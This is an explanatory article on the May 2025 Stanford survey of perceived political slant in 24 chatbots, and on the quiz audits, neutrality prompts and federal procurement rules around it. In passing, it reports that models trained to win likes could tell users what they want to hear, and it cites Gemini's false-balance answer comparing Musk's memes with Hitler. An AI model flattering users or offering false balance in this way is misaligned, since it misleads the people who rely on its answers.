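# The May 2025 Stanford study of perceived political slant in chatbots

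## Why the researchers asked users, and how the study worked

In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew B. Hall published a working paper, "Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations". They asked 10,007 people in the United States to judge the political slant of answers on 30 political topics from 24 large language models, the AI systems that produce a chatbot's text. On average, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed.

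The May 2025 study measured perceived slant, meaning the lean toward one political party or side that readers report seeing in an answer. Their reports need not match any outside standard of accuracy or balance. To call an answer politically biased is a stronger claim, because it means the answer departs from some standard of neutrality, and people who study models do not agree on that standard.

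Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, complained that the field had no general definition of political bias and proposed one. They present a model with left-wing and right-wing statements and, for each side, subtract the share it disagrees with from the share it agrees with. They then subtract the left-wing figure from the right-wing figure and halve the result to get the model's bias. A model that agreed with every left-wing statement and rejected every right-wing one would score −1, and one that agreed equally with both sides would score zero. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* sets out a broader definition, which also covers one-sided framing and selective evidence, "even when individual facts are correct". Under either definition, a model could be biased without any reader noticing, or unbiased while many readers thought it was biased.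 According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Hall acknowledged that an answer can seem neutral but be wrong, and that a right answer may not seem neutral.

### Quizzes and computer-scored text

Before the May 2025 study, researchers who wanted to know a model's politics usually gave it a questionnaire written for people. David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand did this on a large scale. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, put 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 tests. (The matching number is a coincidence. Rozado ran the tests in December 2023 and January 2024, on models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the 24 models of the May 2025 study are a different set.)

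Each of Rozado's prompts contained a test question, the permitted answers and some wording that nudged the model to choose one of them. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then matched the reply to a permitted answer. If none fitted, as with a reply that the model had no political preferences, Rozado's program repeated the question, up to ten times. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of center. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist.

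Other researchers who quizzed ChatGPT reported a left lean too. The weak point of these audits is that they push the model to pick an answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the most popular quiz, the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that had used it on language models, 10 of which had pushed the model to pick an answer. Without that pressure, four of the ten models they tested never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. In 95 of the 100 unusable replies they read, the model emphasized that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

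A quiz that forces a choice therefore records a position where the model, left alone, would often have taken none. The result also depends on the wording. Röttger and colleagues asked for the model's view in ten nearly identical ways. Between two of these wordings, GPT-3.5's score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one, a bigger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. The positions changed again when the researchers let models answer in open-ended text.

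The left lean mostly persisted when researchers changed the tests. Both models in the wording experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than their exact position. Rozado also repeated the 2024 tests without the closing nudge, and with longer replies allowed, and found little change apart from more refusals. Faulborn and colleagues compared the Political Compass Test with items from the World Values Survey, an established academic questionnaire, collecting 88,110 replies to the two sets of statements under 30 versions of the prompt. They concluded that the test had exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. Models trained to follow instructions were still generally left of center, though GPT-4 was close to the middle.

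Another limit of political quizzes is that some models, including newer ones, refuse to answer them. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a trial of seven chatbots on two political quizzes in which Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. Researchers can learn little from a quiz about a model that won't take it, even though people still ask that model about gun control and read its answers.

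Computers can also score the ordinary text that models write, which is closer to what people read than answers to forced-choice questions. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) conceded that forced choices do not reflect typical use and added three other methods. The first compared the models' policy writing with 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress and 1,000 typical of Republicans. In the second, an AI grader (a model that scores models' answers in place of people) labeled policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. In the third, the grader rated how warmly the models wrote about 290 public figures. The conversational models leaned left on all three measures and on a new round of quizzes.

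The agreement is impressive, but each method measures slant differently. Rozado noted that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "gun violence", may be more common in everyday English than phrases typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". The combined ranking put xAI's Grok among the least biased models and two versions of Google's Gemini at the most biased end, while respondents in the May 2025 study, who looked at a later set of models, saw Google's as the closest to neutral and xAI's as among the most slanted. Because the versions differ, these results don't directly contradict each other, but methods that agree on the direction of a lean may still disagree on which company's models lean most.

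### The authors and the March 2025 meeting

Hall is a professor of political economy at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. Grimmer is a political scientist in Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, and Westwood is at Dartmouth College. Hall was also a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy center at Stanford, and Westwood was a visiting fellow there.

On 21 March 2025, Hall held a meeting at Hoover on how to build AI models that Americans across the political spectrum could trust. According to the Hoover Institution, Rozado presented findings that models gave left-of-center answers. Valentina Pyatkin, one of Röttger's co-authors, showed that many leading models hedge or refuse on political questions unless someone orders them to choose or threatens consequences. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington described an experiment with 300 people in which politically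 slanted chatbots changed some participants' minds, which is one reason slant matters.

Westwood offered a different kind of early evidence, about how actual users saw the models. Users' perceptions varied with their own ideology and with the topic, and Westwood called political neutrality in technology "a moving target". If that is right, a single number for a model's politics leaves out the important effect of who is reading.

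In *AI's Political Architecture*, a later essay about the research, Hall (2025) disclosed paid advisory work for Meta and for a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hall calls the work unrelated to the research, but the tie to Meta is still worth knowing about because Meta makes the Llama models.

### From question to score

The case for asking users rests on two claims. The first is that contested political questions have no "ground truth", as Hall puts it in the essay, so there are no correct answers to score a model against. The second is that whether people trust a chatbot on politics depends on how its answers look to them, regardless of how the model scores on a questionnaire. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, which fits some topics better than others. The death penalty debate is largely about values, but a good part of the argument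 over tariffs is about effects that economists can try to measure.

The researchers wanted prompts that resembled what people type. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, which announced the project's public website, describes the 30 topics as among the most salient in American politics. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, gun control, defunding the police, tariffs, and whether Europe and Russia are allies. The researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a model and, as Harrison reports, added some of those prompts to the study. The questions did not presuppose an answer, as in Hall's example: "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?"

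The 24 models came from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some companies had several models, so the researchers could report results by company as well as by model. The main comparison used default answers, which a model writes with no information about the user and no instruction about tone. A separate part of the study added a neutrality prompt, which told the model to take a neutral stance. Using default answers made the comparison fair because every model answered the same question under the same conditions. However, they do not cover chatbots that have learned a user's opinions over months of conversation.

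For example, respondents saw an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty as left-leaning. The answer supported abolition because execution leaves no second chance, and it did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Perceived slant and OpenAI's definition of political bias probably agree in this case, because the answer leaves out one side of a live dispute. They would differ for an answer that reported a well-established fact one party disliked.

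The researchers used paired comparison. Each respondent saw two answers to the same question, without the names of the models that wrote them, and judged them against each other. Hiding the names keeps opinions about Elon Musk or Google out of the ratings. Showing two answers gives respondents a point of comparison, which helps when few people have a fixed idea of what a neutral paragraph on school vouchers looks like. But an answer may look more slanted beside a carefully balanced one than beside a polemic, so a score can depend partly on the other answers in the pool.

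As Grimmer described the task in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers asked respondents which of the two answers was more biased, with "both" and "neither" as further options, and then asked about the direction of the bias. Respondents had no definition of "bias" like OpenAI's to apply and relied on their own reading, so the study still measured perceived slant. They also assessed the quality of the answers and reported their interest in using the model that wrote them.

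The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people. That is an average of exactly 18 each, which suggests that everyone completed the same number. Each combination of model and topic received about 250 judgments, so the researchers could report how people perceived a model on a single issue as well as overall. Hall describes the participants as a representative sample of Americans.

The researchers averaged the judgments for each model into a score, where negative means a lean toward Democrats and positive a lean toward Republicans. Fox Business reported a score of −0.17 for one OpenAI model. Grimmer said the answers also show what share of a model's responses people see as biased, which is separate from the direction of the bias.

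A small example shows why both are useful. Everything in it is invented, including the coding, which is a simplified one. An answer gets −1 when a respondent says it is slanted toward Democrats, +1 when the respondent says it is slanted toward Republicans, and 0 otherwise. So if someone picks the first answer of a pair as the more slanted and says it favors Democrats, the first answer gets −1 and the second gets 0. If the respondent says neither is slanted, both get 0. Suppose three answers each collect 20 judgments:

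| Invented answer | Slanted to Democrats (−1) | Not slanted (0) | Slanted to Republicans (+1) | Share judged slanted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 3 | 55% | −0.25 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 0 | 25% | −0.25 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 0 |

For answer A, the sum is −8 + 3 = −5, which divided by 20 gives −0.25. Answer B has the same score, even though three quarters of its readers saw no slant and more than half of A's readers saw some. Answer C scores zero because its readers disagreed about which side it favored, though hardly any of them thought it was neutral.

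In a country as divided as the United States, an average can hide partisan disagreement. If every Republican saw a left slant and every Democrat saw a right slant, the average could land near zero and look like neutrality. The researchers therefore also broke the judgments down by the respondent's party, with independents as a third group. If only Republicans saw a model as left-leaning, its score might mostly reflect its readers' politics. That explanation is less plausible when Democrats see the same lean, even a smaller one.

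## What respondents saw, and what a neutrality prompt changed

Democrats and Republicans both saw a left slant, but Democrats saw less of it. Harrison reports that Republicans perceived one in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in the models of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Respondents' own politics therefore affected how much slant they saw, but can't easily explain why both parties saw it lean left.

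OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Elon Musk's xAI ranked second among both Democrats and Republicans, even though the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, meaning that their distance from zero was small enough to be due to chance. Because Google's average is so close to zero, a tiny change in it could double or halve the ratio, so the order of OpenAI and Google is more reliable than the fourfold difference.

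Democrats saw a left slant at seven of the eight companies, even though two of the eight had averages indistinguishable from neutral. The counts by party probably include any average to the left of zero, however small. Consistent with this, Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, put DeepSeek in a middle group with Anthropic, Meta and xAI and described all four as left-leaning to different degrees.

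The researchers' summaries differ in a similar way. In the abstract, they write that respondents saw "nearly all" models as significantly left-leaning. In a list of key findings published with a shorter version of the abstract, they write that "all have a left-leaning slant". Grimmer told Fox Business that the biggest surprise was finding at least a slight left lean in every model. Both claims can be true if all 24 averages were left of zero but a few were too close to it to be statistically significant.

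### What a score of −0.17 means

Fox Business gave detailed results for two models, OpenAI's o3 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025:

| Model | Average score | Topics with a left slant | Topics with no slant | Topics with a right slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

The Fox Business article does not give the end points of the scale. If it runs from −1 to +1, like the invented example in the previous section, o3's score of −0.17 means that judgments of a Democratic slant outnumbered judgments of a Republican one by 17 in every 100. That could mean 26 in 100 readers found a Democratic slant, 9 found a Republican one and 65 found none, but a much more divided set of readers could produce the same average.

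A slant this small can still be statistically clear because each model received about 7,500 judgments. If 65% of the judgments of o3 found no slant, the rest split 26% to 9%, and every judgment was independent, the margin of error on o3's average would be about ±0.013. An average of −0.17 would then be very unlikely to arise by chance. The true margin is probably somewhat wider because each respondent gave many judgments. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a slightly wider margin could make the average of −0.02 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

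On a single topic, with about 250 judgments per model, the margin in the same example grows to about 0.07. If the researchers used a test like this to sort the topics, Gemini may still have had a slant on the 21 topics where it showed none, but one too small for 250 judgments to detect. Chance would also make a neutral model look slanted on one or two topics out of 30, so Gemini's three right-leaning topics are weak evidence that it leans right on anything.

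An average near zero can also come from strong answers on both sides that cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions of 43 models with those of legislators, judges and voters, and found that models with moderate overall scores often took strongly partisan positions on single topics, some to the left and some to the right. This doesn't seem to explain Gemini's score in the May 2025 study, since respondents saw no slant on most topics.

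The researchers write in the abstract that "one widely used model" leans left on 24 of 30 topics, but they do not name it there. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only six left-leaning topics and o3 had 27, so they must mean another model, unless they counted o3's topics differently. Another OpenAI model is a reasonable guess. According to Shibu, OpenAI had introduced o3 only in April, to paying ChatGPT users, so "widely used" would be an odd description of it.

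### One question, different answers

The answers on the death penalty show more clearly than the scores what respondents were reacting to. Alibaba's model argued for abolition, writing that ending the death penalty "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and respondents saw its argument as left-leaning. An answer from a Google model acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for each side and ended by noting that "states remain divided on its use". Respondents saw a Gemini answer to this question as neutral.

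Harrison quotes the Google answer while discussing the neutrality prompt, and it is unclear whether the model wrote it with or without that prompt. Hall's essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, also draws on a late-summer 2025 rerun of the study. It presents the answer from Alibaba's model alongside a neutral one from Gemini and one from Amazon's Nova that respondents scored as fairly right-slanted. A model's answer to a question about the death penalty evidently doesn't have to slant left.

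The dispute over the death penalty is largely about values, so a supporter could find the Alibaba answer slanted even if everything in it were true. That answer makes a recommendation, leaves out the opposing arguments and sounds certain, while Google's does none of these. Because the answers differ in several ways at once, the example can't show which difference mattered most to readers.

### The neutrality prompt

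The neutrality prompt experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the instructions but not the questions. The researchers added a simple request for neutrality to the system instructions, the text a model receives before the user's question, and asked respondents to judge the new answers. Neither version of the abstract quotes the request. Its exact wording could matter, since Röttger and colleagues substantially changed a model's quiz scores with trivial changes of wording. A company that writes its own neutrality prompt may therefore get a larger or smaller effect.

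The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Respondents saw less slant in them and, according to Harrison, rated them higher in quality. Polarization Research Lab described the fall in perceived left slant as significant and as strongest among Republicans. This would be expected if Republicans saw the most slant to begin with, since their ratings had the most room to fall.

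In their key findings, the researchers suggest that perceived slant fell because the prompt made the models use more ambivalent words. They are right to say only that this "appears to be" the reason, because the prompt could also change the content of an answer. A model may drop its recommendation and add the other side's best arguments, and words like "complex" tend to come with those changes. It could also keep its recommendation and only soften the language. If readers respond mainly to the softer language, a company could lower its perceived slant without making its answers more balanced. Researchers would have to vary tone and content separately to learn which one readers respond to.

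The study's two abstracts differ slightly on how the prompt affected people's interest in using the models. In the shorter one, the researchers write that users "report more interest in using the model in the future, on average". In the longer one, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), they write more narrowly that Republican users report "modestly increased interest". Both could be accurate. For example, if Republicans were 40% of respondents and their interest rose by five points on a 100-point scale while everyone else's stayed the same, the average would rise by two points.

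The narrower claim is safer to repeat because it specifies which users changed and by roughly how much. It also makes the commercial case for neutrality weaker than the shorter abstract implies. Grimmer told Fox Business that the researchers think perceived slant affects whether people return to a product, which is what AI companies care about. Their evidence is what people said in a survey about future use, which doesn't show whether a neutrality prompt would keep actual customers. A company could test that by comparing how often people return to versions of its chatbot with and without the prompt.

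### Why AI graders could not replace the respondents

Surveying 10,000 people is expensive, and Hall acknowledges that companies can't do it regularly. Because an AI grader would be far cheaper, the researchers tested whether models could predict if a person would see another model's answer as biased. The models did this poorly. Fox Business reported that chatbots failed to detect their own bias, but the key findings are about models judging other models' answers.

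A model can write a more neutral answer on request and yet fail to recognize what people will see as neutral, because the tasks are different. To write the answer, it only has to present both sides and avoid taking one, but to predict the ratings, it has to anticipate how Republicans, Democrats and independents will each react to a particular paragraph, including reactions to words or omissions that seem innocent to other readers.

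This result matters for the AI graders that Rozado and the AI companies have used to score political answers. Hall writes that their grades frequently diverge from the judgments of real Americans, so a company can't use them to show that the public will find its model balanced. A grader with a written definition of political bias might still reliably catch one-sided evidence that most readers miss, even if it predicts perceived slant poorly. The test covered only models available by spring 2025, and later models may predict people's reactions better. To improve these predictions, Hall has proposed that companies regularly survey small groups of users and train AI graders on their responses.

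### Whether models should aim for neutrality

If a short instruction makes answers look more neutral, companies have an easy way to respond to complaints about slant. Aldahoul and colleagues, however, argue that nobody has defined political neutrality well enough to define political bias. They prefer to measure which positions a model expresses and compare them with those of real politicians and voters.

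A September 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, went further. In it, Jillian Fisher, who had spoken at the March 2025 meeting, and her coauthors argue that true neutrality is impossible. A moderate view between left and right is itself a political position, and developers make countless choices about training data and how a model should respond, any of which can introduce a bias.

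Fisher and her coauthors borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight techniques for getting closer to it. Some, such as refusing to answer or setting out several reasonable views, apply to a single answer. Others apply to a whole AI system or to the range of models on the market. The neutrality prompt seems to push models toward setting out several views, which makes it one modest technique among several.

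The May 2025 study avoids some of this problem by letting respondents define the neutral point. A score of zero means that judgments of left and right slant cancel out among a particular group of Americans in 2025. This definition is clear, but the zero point would shift with a different public, or with the same public ten years later. Hall accepts this and wants companies to adjust their models as political norms change. Someone who thinks the American public is badly wrong about an issue will not be much reassured by a model tuned to the public's midpoint.

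A model that presents both sides and never gives an answer can also favor the status quo. Shibu quotes one of the study's questions on whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly "or remain at its current level", and another on whether the United States should add new tariffs or not. Both questions include the option of leaving things as they are, and an answer that leaves readers undecided gives them no reason to want a change. This doesn't always help the same party, since raising the minimum wage was mainly a Democratic cause and new tariffs were Donald Trump's policy. Hall concedes there is "no clean solution" and advises companies to decide which values they will not compromise on and where they are willing to be neutral.

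From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall recounts in the essay that, according to critics, many stations responded by avoiding such issues altogether. Models could likewise refuse to discuss politics, which might keep their perceived slant low but would not help someone trying to understand a ballot measure.

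False balance is probably the most serious danger. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem, and Hall cites the answer as an example of what can go wrong when a company pursues neutrality above all else. Hall thinks models should lay out the tradeoffs when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, and state the conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming.

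Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh how slanted an answer looks. In the longer abstract, the researchers likewise describe perceived slant as only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers might use. This position is sensible, but companies must still decide which questions have settled answers, which is the hardest part of the job. A neutrality prompt that applies equally to every question can't do that for them. Hall calls the decision "enormously difficult" and asks companies to publish how they make it.

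A model that gives balanced answers may still have a preference. The LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a hypothetical model that always gives both sides' arguments but picks the left-wing policy whenever a user makes it choose. Readers might correctly see no slant in its ordinary answers, but those answers wouldn't show them what the model recommends when asked to pick a policy.

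Companies could also offer several models with openly different politics and let people choose. Hall sees the appeal, because no single company would dictate values to everyone, but worries that people would pick models that only tell them what they already believe. In the ratings Hall reports in the essay, partisans rated answers that leaned their own way more highly than other people did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. This suggests that demand for partisan chatbots may be weaker than one would expect, though people could also be quicker to call an answer slanted because they dislike it.

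## How the study entered the dispute over "woke AI"

Within weeks of the study's release, people were citing its finding that users perceived models as slanted as if it showed that the models were slanted. Some of the first to do so were close to the project. On 8 May 2025, Westwood's Polarization Research Lab announced that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all models "are significantly biased toward Democratic views", though the next sentence of the announcement was about which models people perceived as neutral. Two weeks later, Harrison described the study for Stanford's business school under a headline in which models "show partisan bias" and a subheading in which respondents "perceived" it.

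A May 2025 Fox Business article opens with the claim that all major models "portray a left-wing bias". This goes further than the study, which only asked readers how politically slanted the answers looked. A claim that the models are biased needs a standard of neutrality to support it.

The article also implies that members of the public prompted the models, but they read answers that the researchers had already collected. It connects the research to an executive order by President Trump on ideologically neutral AI. This is probably a January 2025 order that called for AI systems free from ideological bias, since the July 2025 order came two months later. The administration's campaign therefore began before the study appeared.

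OpenAI, whose models had the strongest perceived slant, told Fox Business that it designed ChatGPT to help people learn and explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints". It pointed to its Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, under which ChatGPT should "assume an objective point of view" on political questions. It also said that users can customize the chatbot, so their experiences differ.

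Grimmer, Westwood and Hall replied that they had set out to measure how default answers look to users, "not assess the motivations of AI companies". Whatever the reasons, they said, "the models look left-slanted to users by default". OpenAI's account of what it intended and the researchers' account of what readers saw could both be right. The researchers also thought that "like" buttons were too crude to fix the problem, because a click doesn't show whether slant affected the reaction. Models trained to win likes could end up telling users what they want to hear.

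Grimmer wanted companies to use the method themselves and did not call for regulation. Grimmer said it was "way too early" to say what an overarching regulation would look like, and feared that one would "strangle" a young field.

### The July 2025 order

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological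 judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys. Trump wrote in it that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". Vendors can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

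The ban on intentional encoding depends on what developers meant to do, which the researchers had told Fox Business they did not measure. A model could look left-leaning to most Americans without its developer having intended that. A developer could also build in a political judgment on purpose and disclose it. The requirement that models be neutral tools is broader, but the order neither defines "neutral" nor provides a test for it. In a Lawfare discussion, Renée DiResta pointed out that the order does not define "woke" either. Alan Rozenshtein thought the order's opening was written for a political audience, and called the operative provisions a more good-faith attempt to deal with "at least a perceived problem".

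In the order, Trump gives three incidents as evidence. An image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, another model refused to make images celebrating white people, and a third generated the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order contains no reference to the May 2025 study or any other research.

The order accompanied the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on ensuring that advanced AI "protects free speech and American values". Under the plan, models the government buys should be "free from top-down ideological bias". *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, praised the plan overall but listed the bias provision among its "unnecessary regulatory elements". Whether the plan's drafters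 knew of the May 2025 study is not public, and the plan's release two months after the study is not evidence that they did.

Eadicicco's CNN article, *Are AI models 'woke'?*, accurately cited the study as evidence that people see a political lean in some models' answers. Hall, however, told CNN there was "definitely evidence" that models by default "on average take left wing positions". That claim is about the models' positions rather than how people perceive them, and the quizzes by Rozado and others support it more directly than the May 2025 study does.

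Hall also suggested that technology companies may have added guardrails to stop their chatbots from producing offensive content and, in "guarding against backlash from the left," created some of the slant. Eadicicco gave a more general explanation, that models learn from text on the internet and then from people who rate their answers. The study tested neither explanation. Its neutrality prompt showed that instructions can change how slanted an answer looks, but not where the default lean came from. To test Hall's theory, researchers would need people to rate answers from the same model with and without the guardrails, and usually only the company has both versions.

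### The constitutional objection

On the day of the order, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of six AI companies urging them to fight it (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He called the effort "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional". The first charge is the weaker one. Markey wrote that Republicans rely on "anecdotal examples" and mistake "fact-based outcomes" for bias, but he did not address the May 2025 study, which is hard to dismiss as anecdote. The study doesn't prove him wrong, but many Democrats in it saw a slant, which makes it harder to call the complaints baseless.

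Markey's counterexample was a post in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote that xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its training is poor evidence of how the company trained it. Respondents in the May 2025 study also saw xAI's models as left-leaning, so if xAI did try this, it had not made the models seem right-leaning to them.

Markey wrote that "even if the claims of bias were accurate", using state power to change what the companies' chatbots say would be "dangerous and unconstitutional". Many of the companies have federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars, so they have a reason to avoid any output that might upset the administration. According to Eadicicco, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each won a $200 million defense award that same month.

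Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar at Hoover, had made a related argument at Hall's March 2025 meeting, saying that any law mandating neutral AI models would probably violate the First Amendment, according to the Hoover Institution. Volokh thought the amendment would also protect most of what models write, including false statements that are not libelous. Participants largely agreed that the government should not mandate neutrality, because someone would have to decide what counts as neutral.

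Volokh spoke four months before the order, about a different kind of measure. The order doesn't require all models to be neutral, and American courts usually give the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. But they have struck down funding conditions that control what a recipient says outside the funded program. The order therefore looks like an ordinary purchasing rule if a company can sell the government a specially configured version and leave its public chatbot alone, though Markey's objection becomes much stronger if companies have to retrain the model that everyone uses.

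The administration's explanation supports Markey on this point. At a September 2025 hearing, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, called the order a "critical tool" for moving companies toward truth-seeking models. He said that because companies were so eager to sell to the government, "we have a lot of leverage". He hoped for accurate models for "the American people", a wider aim than accurate models for federal offices.

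Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Kratsios why agencies including the Pentagon had reportedly bought Grok after it produced racist and antisemitic content. Kratsios answered that the administration took truth-seeking seriously "no matter what type of bias," but did not defend the purchase or say what would happen to it. Neither mentioned the May 2025 study, which would have helped little because a survey about 30 policy topics can't measure how often a chatbot produces hate speech.

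### From the order to contracts

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to tell agencies how to apply it. OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), came out on 11 December, three weeks late. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where feasible.

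Every vendor of a model must supply at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

None of these has to include a test of political slant. An agency that wants more information can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. The guidance does not set a score that a model must reach or mention the May 2025 study.

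Agencies must let their staff report outputs that break the principles, so users do have a role. But complaints differ from the study's ratings as evidence, because people report answers that annoy them and rarely those that seem fine. An agency could receive a hundred complaints and still not know whether one answer in ten looks slanted or one in ten thousand.

In Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) argued that the guidance is too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies must include the new terms in new contracts, but they only have to revise old ones "to the extent practicable", ideally before extending them.

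The rules then changed again as agencies turned them into contract language. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause and asked for comments. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected over the summer of 2026, and the disputed parts included the draft's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The revised clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly dropped that term, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

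The remaining requirements are close to the truth-seeking principle, but the duty is softer. A contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that gives factual, objective answers. Ideological neutrality survives mainly in the government's right to test models automatically for "bias" and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that significantly increases bias in a model's output. If the government uses AI graders for these tests, the May 2025 study is a reason for caution, because the models in it were poor at predicting what people would see as biased.

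The Pentagon kept the original wording. In a memo dated 20 October 2026, its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them templates for requesting documents and writing the principles into contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that defense offices may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. So in December 2026, a company selling the same model to two parts of the government could face noticeably different terms. The General Services Administration had not yet turned its clause into a formal regulation.

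### The conservative case and its evidence

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has published the fullest recent argument from the administration's side of politics. In *AI Transparency*, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) argue that AI companies' hidden choices about training data, human feedback and system prompts shape what millions of people read about politics. They want Congress to require the largest developers to publish the values they want a model to follow, and developers of advanced models to publish their tests for ideological neutrality. Government shouldn't set the "ideological dial", they write, but "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set". They argue that customers could then switch to another model, and courts could compare a company's conduct with the rest of the industry's.

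This proposal avoids much of Markey's objection because it would not restrict the views that companies' models may express. Requiring disclosure can raise its own First Amendment questions, but it is a milder demand than requiring neutrality.

Burtell and Mahmood are less careful with their report's evidence than with its remedy. They write that 23 of 24 models leaned left across economic, social and cultural questions. That finding comes from Rozado's 2024 set of questionnaires, though readers could easily attribute it to the May 2025 study, and the summary omits the one test that classed most models as centrist. They also cite, as evidence of deliberate bias, an online exchange that could easily have been a joke. The investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI steer its model toward "better policies", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked him for the "feature request" and promised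 to do it.

They don't cite the May 2025 study, which would have been more useful to them on one point. OpenAI had already published the kind of document they want, including an instruction to be objective, yet respondents still saw its models as the most slanted. Disclosing a company's intentions therefore can't replace testing its models' answers. In a 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, another conservative think tank, Rozado called for independent platforms to monitor political bias, which would help provide such tests.

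Members of Congress have also relied on other research. In May 2026, Representatives Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to seven AI companies asking whether they had audited their models' answers about candidates and would publish the results before the midterm elections (Representative Lawler's office, 2026). They pointed to research on wrong answers to basic voter questions and a ranking of the websites that models cite most. They also asked the companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign websites, which would benefit politicians at least as much as voters. At a House hearing the next month, Representative Griffith cited a Washington Post test of chatbots, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Mr. Griffith presses witnesses on AI political bias, cites Washington Post study* (2026).

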